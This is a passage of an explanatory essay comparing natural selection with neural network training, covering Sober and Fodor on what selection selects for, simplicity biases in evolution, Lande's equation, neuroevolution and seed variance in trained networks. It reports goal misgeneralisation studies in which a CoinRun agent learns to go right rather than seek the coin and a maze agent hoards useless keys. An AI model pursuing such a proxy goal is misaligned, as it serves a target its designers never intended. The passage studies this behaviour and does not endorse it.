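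Selection does not seem to need a detector that compares a heart's pumping with its thumping before the pumping can have its effect. An animal whose heart stops pumping dies, and its death reduces the share of such animals in the next generation, whether or not anyone could tell what killed it.

They are right that you can't work out from the general theory whether hearts spread because they pump blood or because they make a thumping noise. But you can't work out the Moon's mass from the law of gravity alone either. Likewise, someone could know everything about gradient descent in general and still have to read CoinRun's code to learn which object earns points. Most theories would be defective if needing facts about the particular case were a defect.

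They also object to Sober's definition. Biologists say that there was selection for pumping *because* pumping increased reproductive success. If the first part of that sentence just means the second, they argue, the sentence explains nothing, just as John's being a bachelor doesn't explain his being unmarried. Sober agrees that a trait's causing reproductive success and there being selection for it are the same thing, but he doesn't see that as a defect.

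The definition still leaves open why nearly all the animals have hearts today. One answer is that their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped them reproduce. That answer isn't true by definition, because hearts could also have spread by chance, or because the gene for them sat next to a useful one. Sober also defines a trait as an *adaptation* for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because having it caused organisms to do that thing. The heart is an adaptation for pumping blood if hearts spread because pumping blood helped animals reproduce. This second definition distinguishes the trait from its useful effect, which matters for CoinRun.

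### The sorting device

Sober's best-known illustration is a child's toy, a closed container with several disks inside, one above another, each with smaller holes than the one above. The balls in the toy are red, yellow or green, and all the balls of one colour are the same size. When a child shakes it, the small green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the large red ones stay on top. The shaking selects the green balls for the bottom because of their size, not their colour.

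Fodor discusses a simpler version in a note to *Against Darwinism*. Someone pours a mixture of pebbles through a filter with round holes. The round pebbles pass and the square ones don't, and all the round pebbles happen to be red. We want to say that the filter selects for roundness, since a round green pebble would also have passed.

Fodor agrees. He also agrees that the filter has no mind, and he thinks it would be contrived to invent a special law for machines of this kind. Instead, he says, "what grounds the counterfactuals in Sober's example is the structure of the mechanism". This is a large concession, because Fodor had bet that only a mind or a law could ground them, though he had told his readers to see the note before taking the bet.

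Sober then asks why nature should not contain similar mechanisms. A bird that eats the moths it can see is as much a physical mechanism as a plate with holes. In the published version of the note, which Sober quotes, Fodor seems to accept that nature contains mechanisms that select, but he says they are so varied that no general theory could cover them. That variety may be a problem for the theory, but it gives no reason to doubt that there is a fact about what each mechanism selects for.

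Fodor also says that Darwinian selection requires competition, whereas the filter would do the same thing to a single pebble. If this is a reason to treat the filter as a special case, then ordinary network training belongs with the filter, because training usually adjusts one network without comparing it with rivals. Fodor's concession would then apply to training even if it didn't apply to evolution.

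*What Darwin Got Wrong* also objects that whether a sieve selects for being small or for being large depends on what its user wants. A cook sieving flour wants the small particles that fall through, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large pieces left behind. Replying in 2010, Sober accepts this. He had simply stipulated that the aim of the game was to reach the bottom. But the sieve sorts by size in either case, and a user who wanted something else could not make it sort by colour just by wanting it. Natural selection also requires less stipulation than the toy, since it always favours traits that increase survival and reproduction.

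In training, a programmer sets the aim by specifying whether a high number is good or bad. What gets a high number then depends on how the code works.

### Running the training again

The rule in CoinRun's code that rewards touching the coin is like the holes in the filter. It determines what would have earned points in levels that nobody generated. A character would have scored by touching a coin in the middle of a level, but not by reaching the far end without touching one.

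Engineers can also keep the training program, the levels and the *random seed*, which is the number a program uses to generate all its apparently random choices. They can then repeat a training run and change one thing, such as where the coin lies, though small differences in how computers do arithmetic can keep two runs from matching exactly. Langosco and colleagues published the code for their games and training, and they report that the behaviour they found was consistent across several seeds.

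An engineer can break the link between the coin and the end of the level in several places, and each change answers a different question:

| What the engineer changes | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Which events earn points, while the agent plays exactly as before | What caused the reward |
| Where the coin lies when the finished agent plays | What the agent learned to do |
| Where the coin lies during training, followed by a new training run | What training would have produced from different levels |

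The small model with the coin and the wall shows why the target of training should be distinguished from what the network learns. The target was definitely the coin, because moving the wall while the coin stayed still would not have changed the right answer. Yet gradient descent from zero gave the coin and the wall a weight of ½ each.

Suppose an engineer adds an example in which the coin and the wall are apart, and reruns the training from zero. With small enough steps, gradient descent will approach the one remaining perfect fit, which follows the coin. The new run confirms that the target was the coin all along, but it produces a second model and leaves the first with its two weights of ½.

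Knowing what a filter sorts for tells you what the pebbles that pass through it are like, because a round pebble is round before it reaches the hole and stays round afterward. Training, however, changes the network it scores, and it scores what the network does in particular episodes, not how the network chooses what to do. One can therefore know exactly which events were rewarded and still not know what kind of network produced them.

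### What earned the reward and what the agent learned

By Sober's test, there was selection for touching the coin in CoinRun, since that is what caused the reward.

One can also apply the test to the tendency that brought the agent to the coin, which might have been to go right or to go towards coins wherever they are. But a tendency can only have helped the agent earn points if the agent had it. The trained agent mostly went right even after the coin had moved, so the tendency to go right had probably been earning its points.

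Researchers at DeepMind ran something like a gene knockout by making the coin invisible to the agent. Touching the coin still earned points, and the agent's reward hardly changed. If they had instead left the coin visible and removed its points, the reward would have fallen to zero. The reward therefore depended on touching the coin but very little on seeing it. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

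These tests were run on finished agents. An earlier version of the network could have relied on the coin more, and the finished one may still have relied on it a little. To find out, someone would have to save copies of the network during training and run the same tests on each.

The agent's tendency to go right fits Sober's definition of an adaptation for touching the coin, since training strengthened that tendency because it led to the coin. Saying that training selected for touching the coin is consistent with saying that the agent learned to go right, because touching the coin was an effect of the tendency to go right.

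The same is true of Fodor's frog. Its ancestors got food from catching flies, not from catching black dots as such, since a metal pellet contains no food, so there was selection for catching flies. But the trait that spread may have been a tendency to snap at any small dark thing that moved. A frog that could tell flies from pellets might have done just as well, or better if the pond had contained a few pellets, but selection could not have favoured it if no such frog ever lived. Sober builds this into his account of selection, which compares a trait with the alternatives actually present in the population.

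Gradient descent is less limited here because it doesn't need a variant to appear first. But it makes only small changes to the existing network, and in reinforcement learning it also depends on what the agent tries. If no nearby network would turn back for a coin, or if the agent never plays a level in which turning back would increase its reward, training has nothing to strengthen. The reward can therefore favour touching the coin throughout training without a coin-seeking agent ever appearing.

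Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows that this can happen even when two goals would not earn equal reward. An agent in a maze of keys and chests earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected keys would usually find a chest to open. The researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent typically went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

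Here the causal test gives more than one answer. Thumping didn't benefit the animals with hearts, but collecting keys did help the agent earn rewards, because it needed keys to open chests. Collecting keys and opening chests were therefore both causes of the reward. Sober's definition excludes mere correlates but keeps every link in the causal chain. The frog's chain runs from snapping at a dot, through catching a fly and digesting it, to leaving more offspring. So one can accept everything Sober says about selection and still doubt that it settles what the frog's inner state is about. The philosopher Rosenberg (2013) accepts Darwin's theory and concludes that the content of mental states is indeterminate.

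### Easier to find out

Sober's reply removes one supposed difference between training and evolution. Flies, not black dots, fed the frogs, and this fact doesn't depend on a written objective or a designer's intention. In CoinRun, the corresponding fact is easy to look up because the objective is written down, and easy to check because the training can be run again. But being easy to check doesn't make a fact more definite, since a coin toss in 1850 had a definite result even if nobody recorded it.

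Fodor's example of the small mammals that outlasted the dinosaurs shows how hard it can be to check which trait was selected for. Perhaps the mammals survived because they were small enough to steal dinosaur eggs, or perhaps because they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures when a meteor changed the climate. That tolerance may itself have depended on their size. Fodor thinks there may be no fact about which explanation is right. On Sober's account there is such a fact, because either the mammals ate enough eggs to matter or they didn't, but the evidence may be lost and nobody can repeat the extinction without the meteor. An engineer with a similar question about CoinRun can move the coin and train another agent.

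## Whether evolution lacks the biases that training has

When several solutions have the same loss, the biases of training determine which one a network reaches. Evolution has a similar bias, because some variants arise far more often than others. Selection can't separate variants that are equally fit, but the difference in how often they arise can break the tie in much the same way as an optimiser's settings do. If evolution were selection alone, as people often describe it, we would have a reason to expect more definite results from training than from evolution.

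### Why simple forms arise more often

Mutations change an organism's genes, and development turns the genes into a body. Biologists call mutations random because they occur independently of what they will do to the body. Some changes to the body are still more likely than others, because more sets of genes can produce the resulting forms. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that simple and symmetrical forms can arise from the most sets of genes. A form with repeated parts needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary without changing the form.

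They illustrate this with monkeys at typewriters. If a typewriter has M keys, a monkey's chance of typing a particular 1,000-digit string is 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program. An instruction to print "01" 500 times takes only 21 characters, so the monkey's chance of producing that 1,000-digit string is at least 1 in M²¹. Most strings have no such short program and stay about as unlikely as before.

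The resulting bound has the same form as the one for networks with random parameters, and two of the researchers, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, had also worked on that result:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−a × K(p) − b)

Here P(p) is the probability that random genes produce the form p, K(p) is the form's approximate complexity, and a and b depend on how development turns genes into forms. For one set of forms, Johnston and colleagues illustrate the bound with a = 0.75 and b = 0. Adding 10 to a form's complexity then lowers its maximum probability by a factor of about 180.

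Their cleanest test is a simulation, because a simulation can make many forms equally fit. Each genome is a string of zeros and ones that specifies up to 16 kinds of square tile and which of their sides stick together. The tiles then assemble into a flat shape. The researchers ran selection 50,000 times on populations of 100 genomes, and every shape with exactly 16 tiles had the same maximum fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. If every shape had been equally likely, probably none of the 17 would have taken over even once.

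Selection explains why the winning shapes had 16 tiles, but it can't explain why so many were symmetrical. The researchers also generated 100 million genomes at random, without selection. A 16-tile shape's frequency among these genomes closely predicted how often it won in the evolving populations. Johnston and colleagues cite the similar match between SGD and random picking in support of their account of evolution.

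They then looked for the same pattern in nature, in the complexes that proteins form when they join together. They measured complexity by the number of different kinds of join a complex needs. Among 1,778 known complexes with six parts, the three most common arrangements accounted for 76.8%. The common arrangements were simple and mostly symmetrical, and frequency fell as complexity rose, much as it did for the tile shapes.

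RNA molecules are chains that fold up as some of their units bond with others. A chain of 30 units can fold into about 3 million different patterns, but only 17,603 appear in a database of natural RNA. Patterns that random sequences produce more often also tend to be more common in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For chains of 100 units, with the patterns grouped into broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92.

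The last example is a published model of the genes and proteins that control cell division in yeast. It has 60 equations with 156 adjustable numbers. The researchers ran the model 5 million times, each time setting every number at random to between a quarter and twice its normal value, and recorded how the level of one important pair of molecules rose and fell. Simple curves were much more common than complicated ones, and the curve for normal yeast was both the simplest and the most common.

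The evidence from nature is weaker than the evidence from the simulation. Symmetrical protein complexes might also be common because they work better, and nobody can rerun their history with all the arrangements equally fit. Johnston and colleagues say that the close match between proteins and tiles is probably partly luck. They also calculated the RNA patterns with a folding program rather than observing them. Still, they found a similar pattern in three quite different systems, and a common cause would be a simpler explanation than a separate advantage for simplicity in each.

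None of these forms is a goal or even a behaviour. A frog may need fewer genetic instructions to snap at anything small and dark than to recognise flies, just as going right may be simpler for a network than finding a coin. But nobody has counted how many frog genomes would produce each of these traits.

### When the common variant gets there first

A bias toward producing certain variants can matter even when the variants differ in fitness, because a fitter but rarer variant may never arise to compete with a common one.

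Suppose that mutation produces variant F once every 10 generations in a large population, and variant R once every 10 million generations. F increases the number of offspring by 1% and R by 2%. Most new mutants die out by chance, even when they are useful. By a standard approximation, the chance that one spreads through the population is twice its advantage, which is 2% for F and 4% for R. A successful F therefore takes 500 generations to arise on average, and a successful R takes 250 million. Once F has spread, R's remaining advantage is only about 1%, so the expected wait for a successful R doubles.

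Johnston and colleagues call this effect the "arrival of the frequent". When development strongly favours some forms, they expect each form to arise in an evolving population roughly in proportion to its P(p), across a wide range of mutation rates and population sizes. They found similar patterns in simulations where they gave shapes random fitnesses.

They expect the effect to be much weaker for traits that many genes influence, such as height. A population usually already contains plenty of variation in such traits, in both directions, so selection doesn't have to wait for a rare mutation. The bias they describe matters most over long periods, when evolution depends on new forms.

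### Inherited variation and the coin's weight

Biologists have an equation for how existing variation in traits affects the outcome. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it from the definition of an average.

Suppose half the animals in a population have a trait value of 1 and half have a value of 3, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The first half leave 0.9 offspring each, the second half leave 1.1, and offspring have the same value as their parents. The new average is ½ × 0.9 × 1 + ½ × 1.1 × 3 = 2.1, an increase of 0.1. Fitness rises by 0.2 as the trait rises by 2, a slope of 0.1, and the slope times the variance is also 0.1.

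If the values had been 0 and 4, with the same slope, the fitnesses would have been 0.8 and 1.2 and the average would have risen by 0.4. The variance here is 4, so the rule holds again. Selection of the same strength moves a trait four times as far if its variance is four times as large.

With several traits the rule becomes *Lande's equation*, named after the biologist Russell Lande:

change in average traits = M × f

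Here f is the *selection gradient*, which lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. M is a table of heritable variation, with the variance of each trait and the *covariance* of each pair, which measures how far offspring inherit the two traits together. For two traits with variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance C, the first trait changes by V₁f₁ + Cf₂ and the second by Cf₁ + V₂f₂.

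The earlier example of the coin and the wall can therefore be run as evolution. A creature has a weight w₁ for the coin's position in yards and a weight w₂ for the wall's position in feet. When the coin and the wall are together, every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 takes the creature exactly to the coin. Suppose that each creature in a large population inherits its own weights, that both weights initially average zero across the population, and that creatures leave more offspring the nearer they stop to the coin.

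A change in w₂ moves the stopping point three times as far as the same change in w₁, so the selection gradient is always in the ratio 1 to 3. If the heritable variances are constant at 9 and 1 and the weights vary independently, the averages change in the ratio 9 × 1 to 1 × 3, or 3 to 1. They stop changing when w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 0.167. Other kinds of variation lead to other solutions:

| Variance of w₁ | Variance of w₂ | Covariance | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Stopping point with the coin at 1 yard and the wall at 0 |
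|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −½ | −0.071 | 0.357 | −0.071 |

The first row is the solution that gradient descent reached from zero, and the second is the one that an optimiser with equal-sized steps reached. Inherited variation can therefore break the tie just as the choice of optimiser did. In the last row, creatures with a higher w₁ tend to inherit a lower w₂. Selection favours raising both weights, but it favours raising w₂ more strongly, which pushes w₁ below zero. If the coin were at 1 yard while the wall was at 0, the average creature would set off in the wrong direction.

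In real populations the variances don't stay constant. As Frank points out, strong selection uses up the variation it acts on, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. In this example, using up the variation would only slow the change, if the weights start out normally distributed, fitness falls off in a bell curve and each offspring copies one parent. But if mutation kept restoring more variation in one weight than in the other, the population would evolve toward a different solution.

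So the selection gradient alone doesn't predict where a population will end up, just as the loss alone doesn't predict what a network will learn. Engineers have the advantage of choosing the optimiser's settings, so they can look them up. A biologist has to estimate M from measurements of relatives, and the relevant M may have been that of a population long extinct.

### Drift among the ties

Once every creature in the population stops at the coin, selection no longer favors some weights over others. The population's average weights can still change, because some creatures happen to leave more offspring than others. Biologists call this *genetic drift*.

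In a population of N, the average of a trait with variance V shifts by chance each generation with a standard deviation of about √(V/N). Suppose that w₁ has a variance of 0.01 among equally fit creatures, each with a w₂ that makes up the difference. In a population of 100, the typical shift is 0.01 a generation. Random shifts partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of generations. If the variance stays the same, the total after 10,000 generations is typically about 1, which is enough to turn a population that mostly follows the wall into one that follows the coin, or the reverse. In a population of 10,000, the total shift over the same period would typically be about 0.1.

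Ordinary training with squared error doesn't drift in this way, because it stops at the first perfect fit it reaches. Other forms of training can keep changing the network after it fits the data perfectly.

Genetic drift is also biased, because a drifting population is less likely to lose a simple form than a complicated one. A simple form can usually be produced by more genomes than a complicated one can, so a larger share of the mutations in those genomes leave the form unchanged.

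### Mutation as a kind of gradient descent

Lande's equation resembles gradient descent, since both calculate a change by multiplying a slope by another quantity. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a closer connection for one simple kind of artificial evolution.

Their method starts with a single network and never calculates a gradient. At each step, a program adds a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss doesn't rise, the program keeps the mutated network. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔL) and otherwise goes back to the old one. A larger β makes the program less likely to keep a mutation that raises the loss.

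About half of all small mutations raise the loss, and the program rejects these more often than the others. The mutations it keeps therefore point downhill on average. As σ gets smaller, the average change in each parameter approaches

−(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss for that parameter)

which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. If β is 1,000 and σ is 0.01, for example, the step size is 0.05. Individual runs also have random noise on top of this average. If β is infinite, so that the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

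The researchers checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine curve. They trained one network, with 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers, once with gradient descent and 100 times with mutation, always from the same starting parameters. The parameters averaged over the 100 mutation runs were almost identical to those from gradient descent. In a test on a smaller network with β at 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs again came close to it.

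Whitelam and colleagues infer that gradient descent and evolution by mutation and selection produce networks that generalise in the same way. If they are right, then when several goals fit the training data equally well, switching from one method to the other would not change which goal the network acquires. But the proof assumes very small mutations. With larger ones, the evolving network follows a different path that may still lead to a good fit, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any reasonable time. The proof also doesn't cover competing populations, sexual reproduction or changes to the network's structure.

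Mutations can differ in size between parameters, and Whitelam and colleagues extend their formula to this case by giving each parameter its own σ. If mutations to w₁ in the model with the coin and the wall have nine times the variance of those to w₂, the average w₁ moves from zero to 0.5 and the average w₂ from zero to 0.167, as they did when selection acted on inherited variances of 9 and 1. Gradient descent would give the same result if the step size were nine times as large for w₁ as for w₂.

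### Objections to the comparison

Other proofs of this kind are meant to cover natural selection itself. They typically assume that what counts as fit never changes, that genes are continuous quantities like a network's parameters, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that only one lineage survives at a time. None of these assumptions holds in real evolution. Critics have also argued that even if they did hold, the proofs would not show that evolution is equivalent to real training.

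One of their objections is about noise, which in SGD comes from the random batches. In the model with yards and feet, the batches can change the length of the steps, but every batch changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, so training from zero still ends at the same weights. Random mutations change the two weights independently, so different runs end at different points on the line of perfect fits. If the program sometimes keeps slightly worse networks, each run continues to wander along the line after reaching it, as a drifting population would.

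On average, mutation produces the same result as gradient descent, but no single creature or network is the average of many runs. Predicting what one lineage will do when the coin moves therefore requires looking at that lineage. This objection is serious here, although it matters less if the only question is whether mutation can lower the loss.

Critics also object that in plain gradient descent the step is always proportional to the slope, whereas in evolution it depends on how strongly selection responds to differences in fitness. The two cases that Whitelam and colleagues analyse support this, because the step is proportional to the slope when β is finite but not when it is infinite. Defenders reply that popular optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps too. In the coin and wall model, doubling or halving every step doesn't change where training ends, as long as the steps stay small.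 The endpoint can change if the two weights are rescaled differently, which happens with Adam but not with a simple change in the strength of selection.

A further objection is that a population can split into groups in a way that a single network can't. Suppose that a creature's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the right output is always 1, so creatures do perfectly if both weights are 1 or both are −1. If a population starts with both weights spread around zero, creatures whose weights have the same sign do better than the rest, so selection can create one group with positive weights and another with negative weights. A single network stays at zero if it starts exactly there, because it has no gradient, and it ends up with two positive weights if it starts with two small positive ones. The population therefore looks more like many training runs from different starting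 points than like one run.

Assuming that the creatures interbreed freely would avoid the split. A creature that inherits a u of 1 from one parent and a v of −1 from the other has an output of −1 and does badly, so mating between the groups reduces reproductive success, and one group will probably take over. But real populations sometimes divide into separate species, so an argument that assumes free interbreeding covers only part of evolution.

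Some people think evolution should be compared to an engineer who chooses a network's architecture and learning rule, and gradient descent to an animal's own learning. They argue that genes don't contain most of what an animal knows, but build a brain that learns during the animal's life and influence what it finds rewarding. Others think evolution specifies much more of the mind directly. If the first group is right, an animal's goals depend both on the biases that affected which genes arose and spread and on the biases in how its brain learns. This may make the goals harder to predict, but it gives evolution more ways to break a tie between possible goals.

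### One equation for many processes

Frank thinks that the likeness between natural selection and training is much more general. He writes almost any process of gradual improvement as

change = M × f + b + ξ

where f is usually the slope of performance and M rescales it, as in Lande's equation. The term b covers changes from other sources, such as the *momentum* in some optimisers, which carries part of the last step over into the next one. The last term, ξ, is random noise. The processes differ mainly in what they use for M:

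| Process | What multiplies the slope | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | One step size for every parameter | The programmer's choice |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the loss's curvature, so that steps are shorter where the slope changes quickly | The loss at the current point |
| Adam | A separate scale for each parameter | The sizes of past gradients |
| CMA-ES, an artificial evolution method | The variances and covariances of the trial solutions | A program that keeps adjusting them |
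| Natural selection | The variances and covariances of traits | Mutation, past selection and chance |

CMA-ES is designed to keep enough variation to go on searching. Natural selection has no such safeguard, so a population can run out of variation in the direction that selection favours.

Frank's equation comes from relabelling the parts of a change. He stresses that it is not an empirical hypothesis, so no experiment could refute it. It therefore can't show that evolution and training will reach the same solution in any given case. Two processes can both fit the equation and still reach different values, such as 0.1 and 0.5. The equation is useful because it shows where to look for the difference. Someone who claims that training has biases and evolution doesn't would have to explain why M counts as a bias when a programmer sets it but not when a population's history does.

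However, natural selection acts on populations, while training usually adjusts a single network. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that gradual adaptation requires a system whose features vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for each change to build on the last. It does not require a population or reproduction. Arthur calls this process *cumulative selection* and counts both natural selection and neural networks as examples.

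His main illustration is a single lock that does not reproduce. It has 23 wheels, each of which can show any of 26 letters. Trying one random setting per second, it would take about 10²⁵ years to find a particular phrase. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the average time would be at most about 10 minutes.

The lock also shows why the route matters. Arthur compares two ways to turn HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. The changes can come in any order if any string of letters is allowed along the way. If every step has to be a real word, there are far fewer routes, and for some pairs of words there may be none. A lineage is similarly constrained because every generation has to survive. Gradient descent also has to find a path, and it can get stuck if every small step would raise the loss. Either process may therefore be unable to reach a solution that fits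 perfectly. Although the two processes belong to the same broad class, they needn't have the same biases, because the routes open to a network depend on its architecture and those open to a lineage depend on its genes and surroundings.

### What a fair test would keep the same

Frogs and networks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether selection breaks ties differently from gradient descent. A frog's genes work through development, its surroundings change, and its ancestors lived in populations that interbred and underwent genetic drift. Any of these could explain a difference in how definite the results are. A fair comparison would run selection and gradient descent from the same starting network, using the same examples and loss.

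Whitelam and colleagues did keep these the same, but their task has no tie like the one in CoinRun. They trained networks to match a curve at many points within an interval, then compared the parameters and losses. They did not look at cases in which two equally good solutions would give different answers. They base their claim that the networks generalise alike on the match between the averaged parameters, which is little evidence of how much individual runs in CoinRun would differ once the coin moved.

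Johnston and colleagues found that selection closely matches random sampling, and earlier work on SGD found the same for gradient descent. The two studies sampled different things, genomes that build shapes and parameters that produce network functions, so they don't establish that selection and gradient descent match each other. They do suggest that in both cases the outcome depends largely on how genes or parameters produce results, whichever search method is used. Neither study shows that the remaining differences are too small to decide between two simple goals.

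One could test this by training CoinRun agents with a genetic algorithm on the original levels and rewards, then moving the coin. The test would still have some confounds. The algorithm would mutate the network's parameters directly, so its simplicity bias would come from the network rather than from a genome and its development. A genetic algorithm also tries many more agents than gradient descent does, and some of them might have experiences that a single agent never has.

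The settings would also matter, because the final weights in the model with the coin and the wall depended on the optimiser and on the inherited variation. Researchers who used only one optimiser and one mutation rate might find a large difference and wrongly attribute it to the contrast between selection and training. To rule this out, they would have to try several optimisers and patterns of mutation, and check whether the results differ more between selection and training than within each.

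## Whether the biases pick the same solution every time

If the biases of training settle which goal a network gets, repeating the training on the same ambiguous data should give the same goal each time, even when something irrelevant to the task changes, such as the random seed. Researchers can test this by training many networks on examples that fit two rules equally well, then giving them cases where the rules require different answers.

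An average over the networks isn't enough to tell what happened. If ten networks follow rule A half the time on average, five may always follow it and five never, or all ten may follow it in half the cases. These possibilities mean different things:

| Result | How often each network follows rule A | What it means for the claim that bias settles the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The same solution every time | Always in all ten, or never in all ten | The claim is right for this combination of network, data and training method |
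| A stable spread | Always in some and never in others, in about the same proportions whenever someone repeats the experiment | The bias settles only the odds, and chance events in each run settle the rest |
| A mixture within one network | In some cases but not in others | The bias doesn't pick either rule, though it may produce the same mixture each time |

When trained from zero, the small model with the coin and the wall always learned the same mixture, with a weight of ½ on the coin and ½ on the wall.

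### Two rules for forming a question

To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. The speaker could be following a rule to move the main verb's auxiliary or a rule to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first-auxiliary rule moves "don't" and produces nonsense. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the right rule, because they learn it despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish the two.

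McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same problem. They generated training sentences from a small grammar with 75 words and left out every question that would have distinguished the rules. After training, they gave the networks the missing kind of sentence and checked which auxiliary came first in the output. They trained each network design 100 times.

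The networks read a sentence one word at a time and update a set of stored numbers after each word. The designs differed in how they update these numbers and in whether they have *attention*, which lets a network look back at earlier words while it writes its answer. It can choose where to look by position alone or by what the words are. This table gives the median share of answers that began with the main verb's auxiliary:

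| Updating method | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs both have gates that control what the network keeps, and engineers often treat them as interchangeable. The updating method and the type of attention both affected which rule the networks learned, though neither has any obvious connection with questions. The two also interacted, since attention that chose by content instead of position moved the simple networks towards the main-verb rule and the GRUs away from it.

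McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to the small detail that a GRU keeps its stored numbers between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's can grow without limit. A number that can keep growing can act as a counter, which may make rules about word order easier to learn. Limiting the stored numbers in the LSTM with attention by position raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limits from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

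In their other task, the network had to change sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swam" into the present tense, which meant choosing a singular or plural verb. In training, the subject and the noun nearest the verb were always both singular or both plural, so either cue gave the right answer. When the cues conflicted, the typical network in every word-by-word design that passed the ordinary test used the nearest noun at least 95% of the time. One of these designs was the GRU that had mostly followed the main verb when forming questions, so the GRU had no general preference for grammatical structure.

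Only one design reliably chose the grammatical rule in both tasks. It processed each sentence along a tree of its correct grammatical structure, and it scored 99% on questions and 94% on tenses. With trees of the wrong shape, it scored 5% and 7%. The tree design could also learn the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training sentences clearly required it, so the correct trees biased it toward the grammatical rule without making the other rule impossible.

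These results support the view that bias can decide between solutions that fit the training data equally well, but the designers have to choose an architecture that gives the bias they want. Sometimes the architecture wasn't enough to determine the solution. Runs of the simple networks with content-based attention differed only in the random seed, yet their scores ranged from 17% to 90%.

### The same network with different seeds

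McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much the seed matters on ordinary text. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting parameters of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

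They then used a test designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it contains only words from that other sentence. This fails on a pair such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, but their performance was fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories. The training data left one part of the behaviour open, and nobody could have identified that part from the standard scores.

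The copies seem to have found different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that did better on these pairs and the copies that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

The order of the training examples alone can make one run generalise differently from another. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on image networks that learned to tell whether two shapes were the same. Each run started from the same pretrained parameters, and only the grouping of the examples into batches was random. In each of the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on three new kinds of image, but one run in one set-up and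 two in the other did much worse on all three.

A training run with a fixed seed produces one network, and that network's disposition is definite even if results vary widely across seeds. A copy of BERT that gets every swapped pair wrong has as definite a disposition as one that gets most of them right. The variation matters for predicting the disposition before training, and for the claim that the data and architecture determine it. In these experiments the data and architecture didn't determine it, because the result also depended on an arbitrarily chosen seed.

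### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in many kinds of system. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution.

One of their examples is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, β measures how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days the person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of

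β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 a day whether β is 0.4 and D is 5 or β is 0.3 and D is 10, so data from the first weeks can't separate these two settings. But each early case infects β × D others, which is 2 in the first setting and 3 in the second. By a standard formula, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β × D. This share is about 15% in the first setting and 30% in the second.

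D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model with gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D. When they drew this value at random, the spread of forecasts depended on the distribution they drew it from. So the spread is stable only for a given way of choosing the starting value, which the researcher also has to decide.

They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On brightened photographs the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered much more for some changes to the images than for others.

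They also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. They then measured how closely each model's tendency to link a profession with women matched the share of women who actually work in it. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. All the models had picked up the stereotype, but the random seeds affected how strongly.

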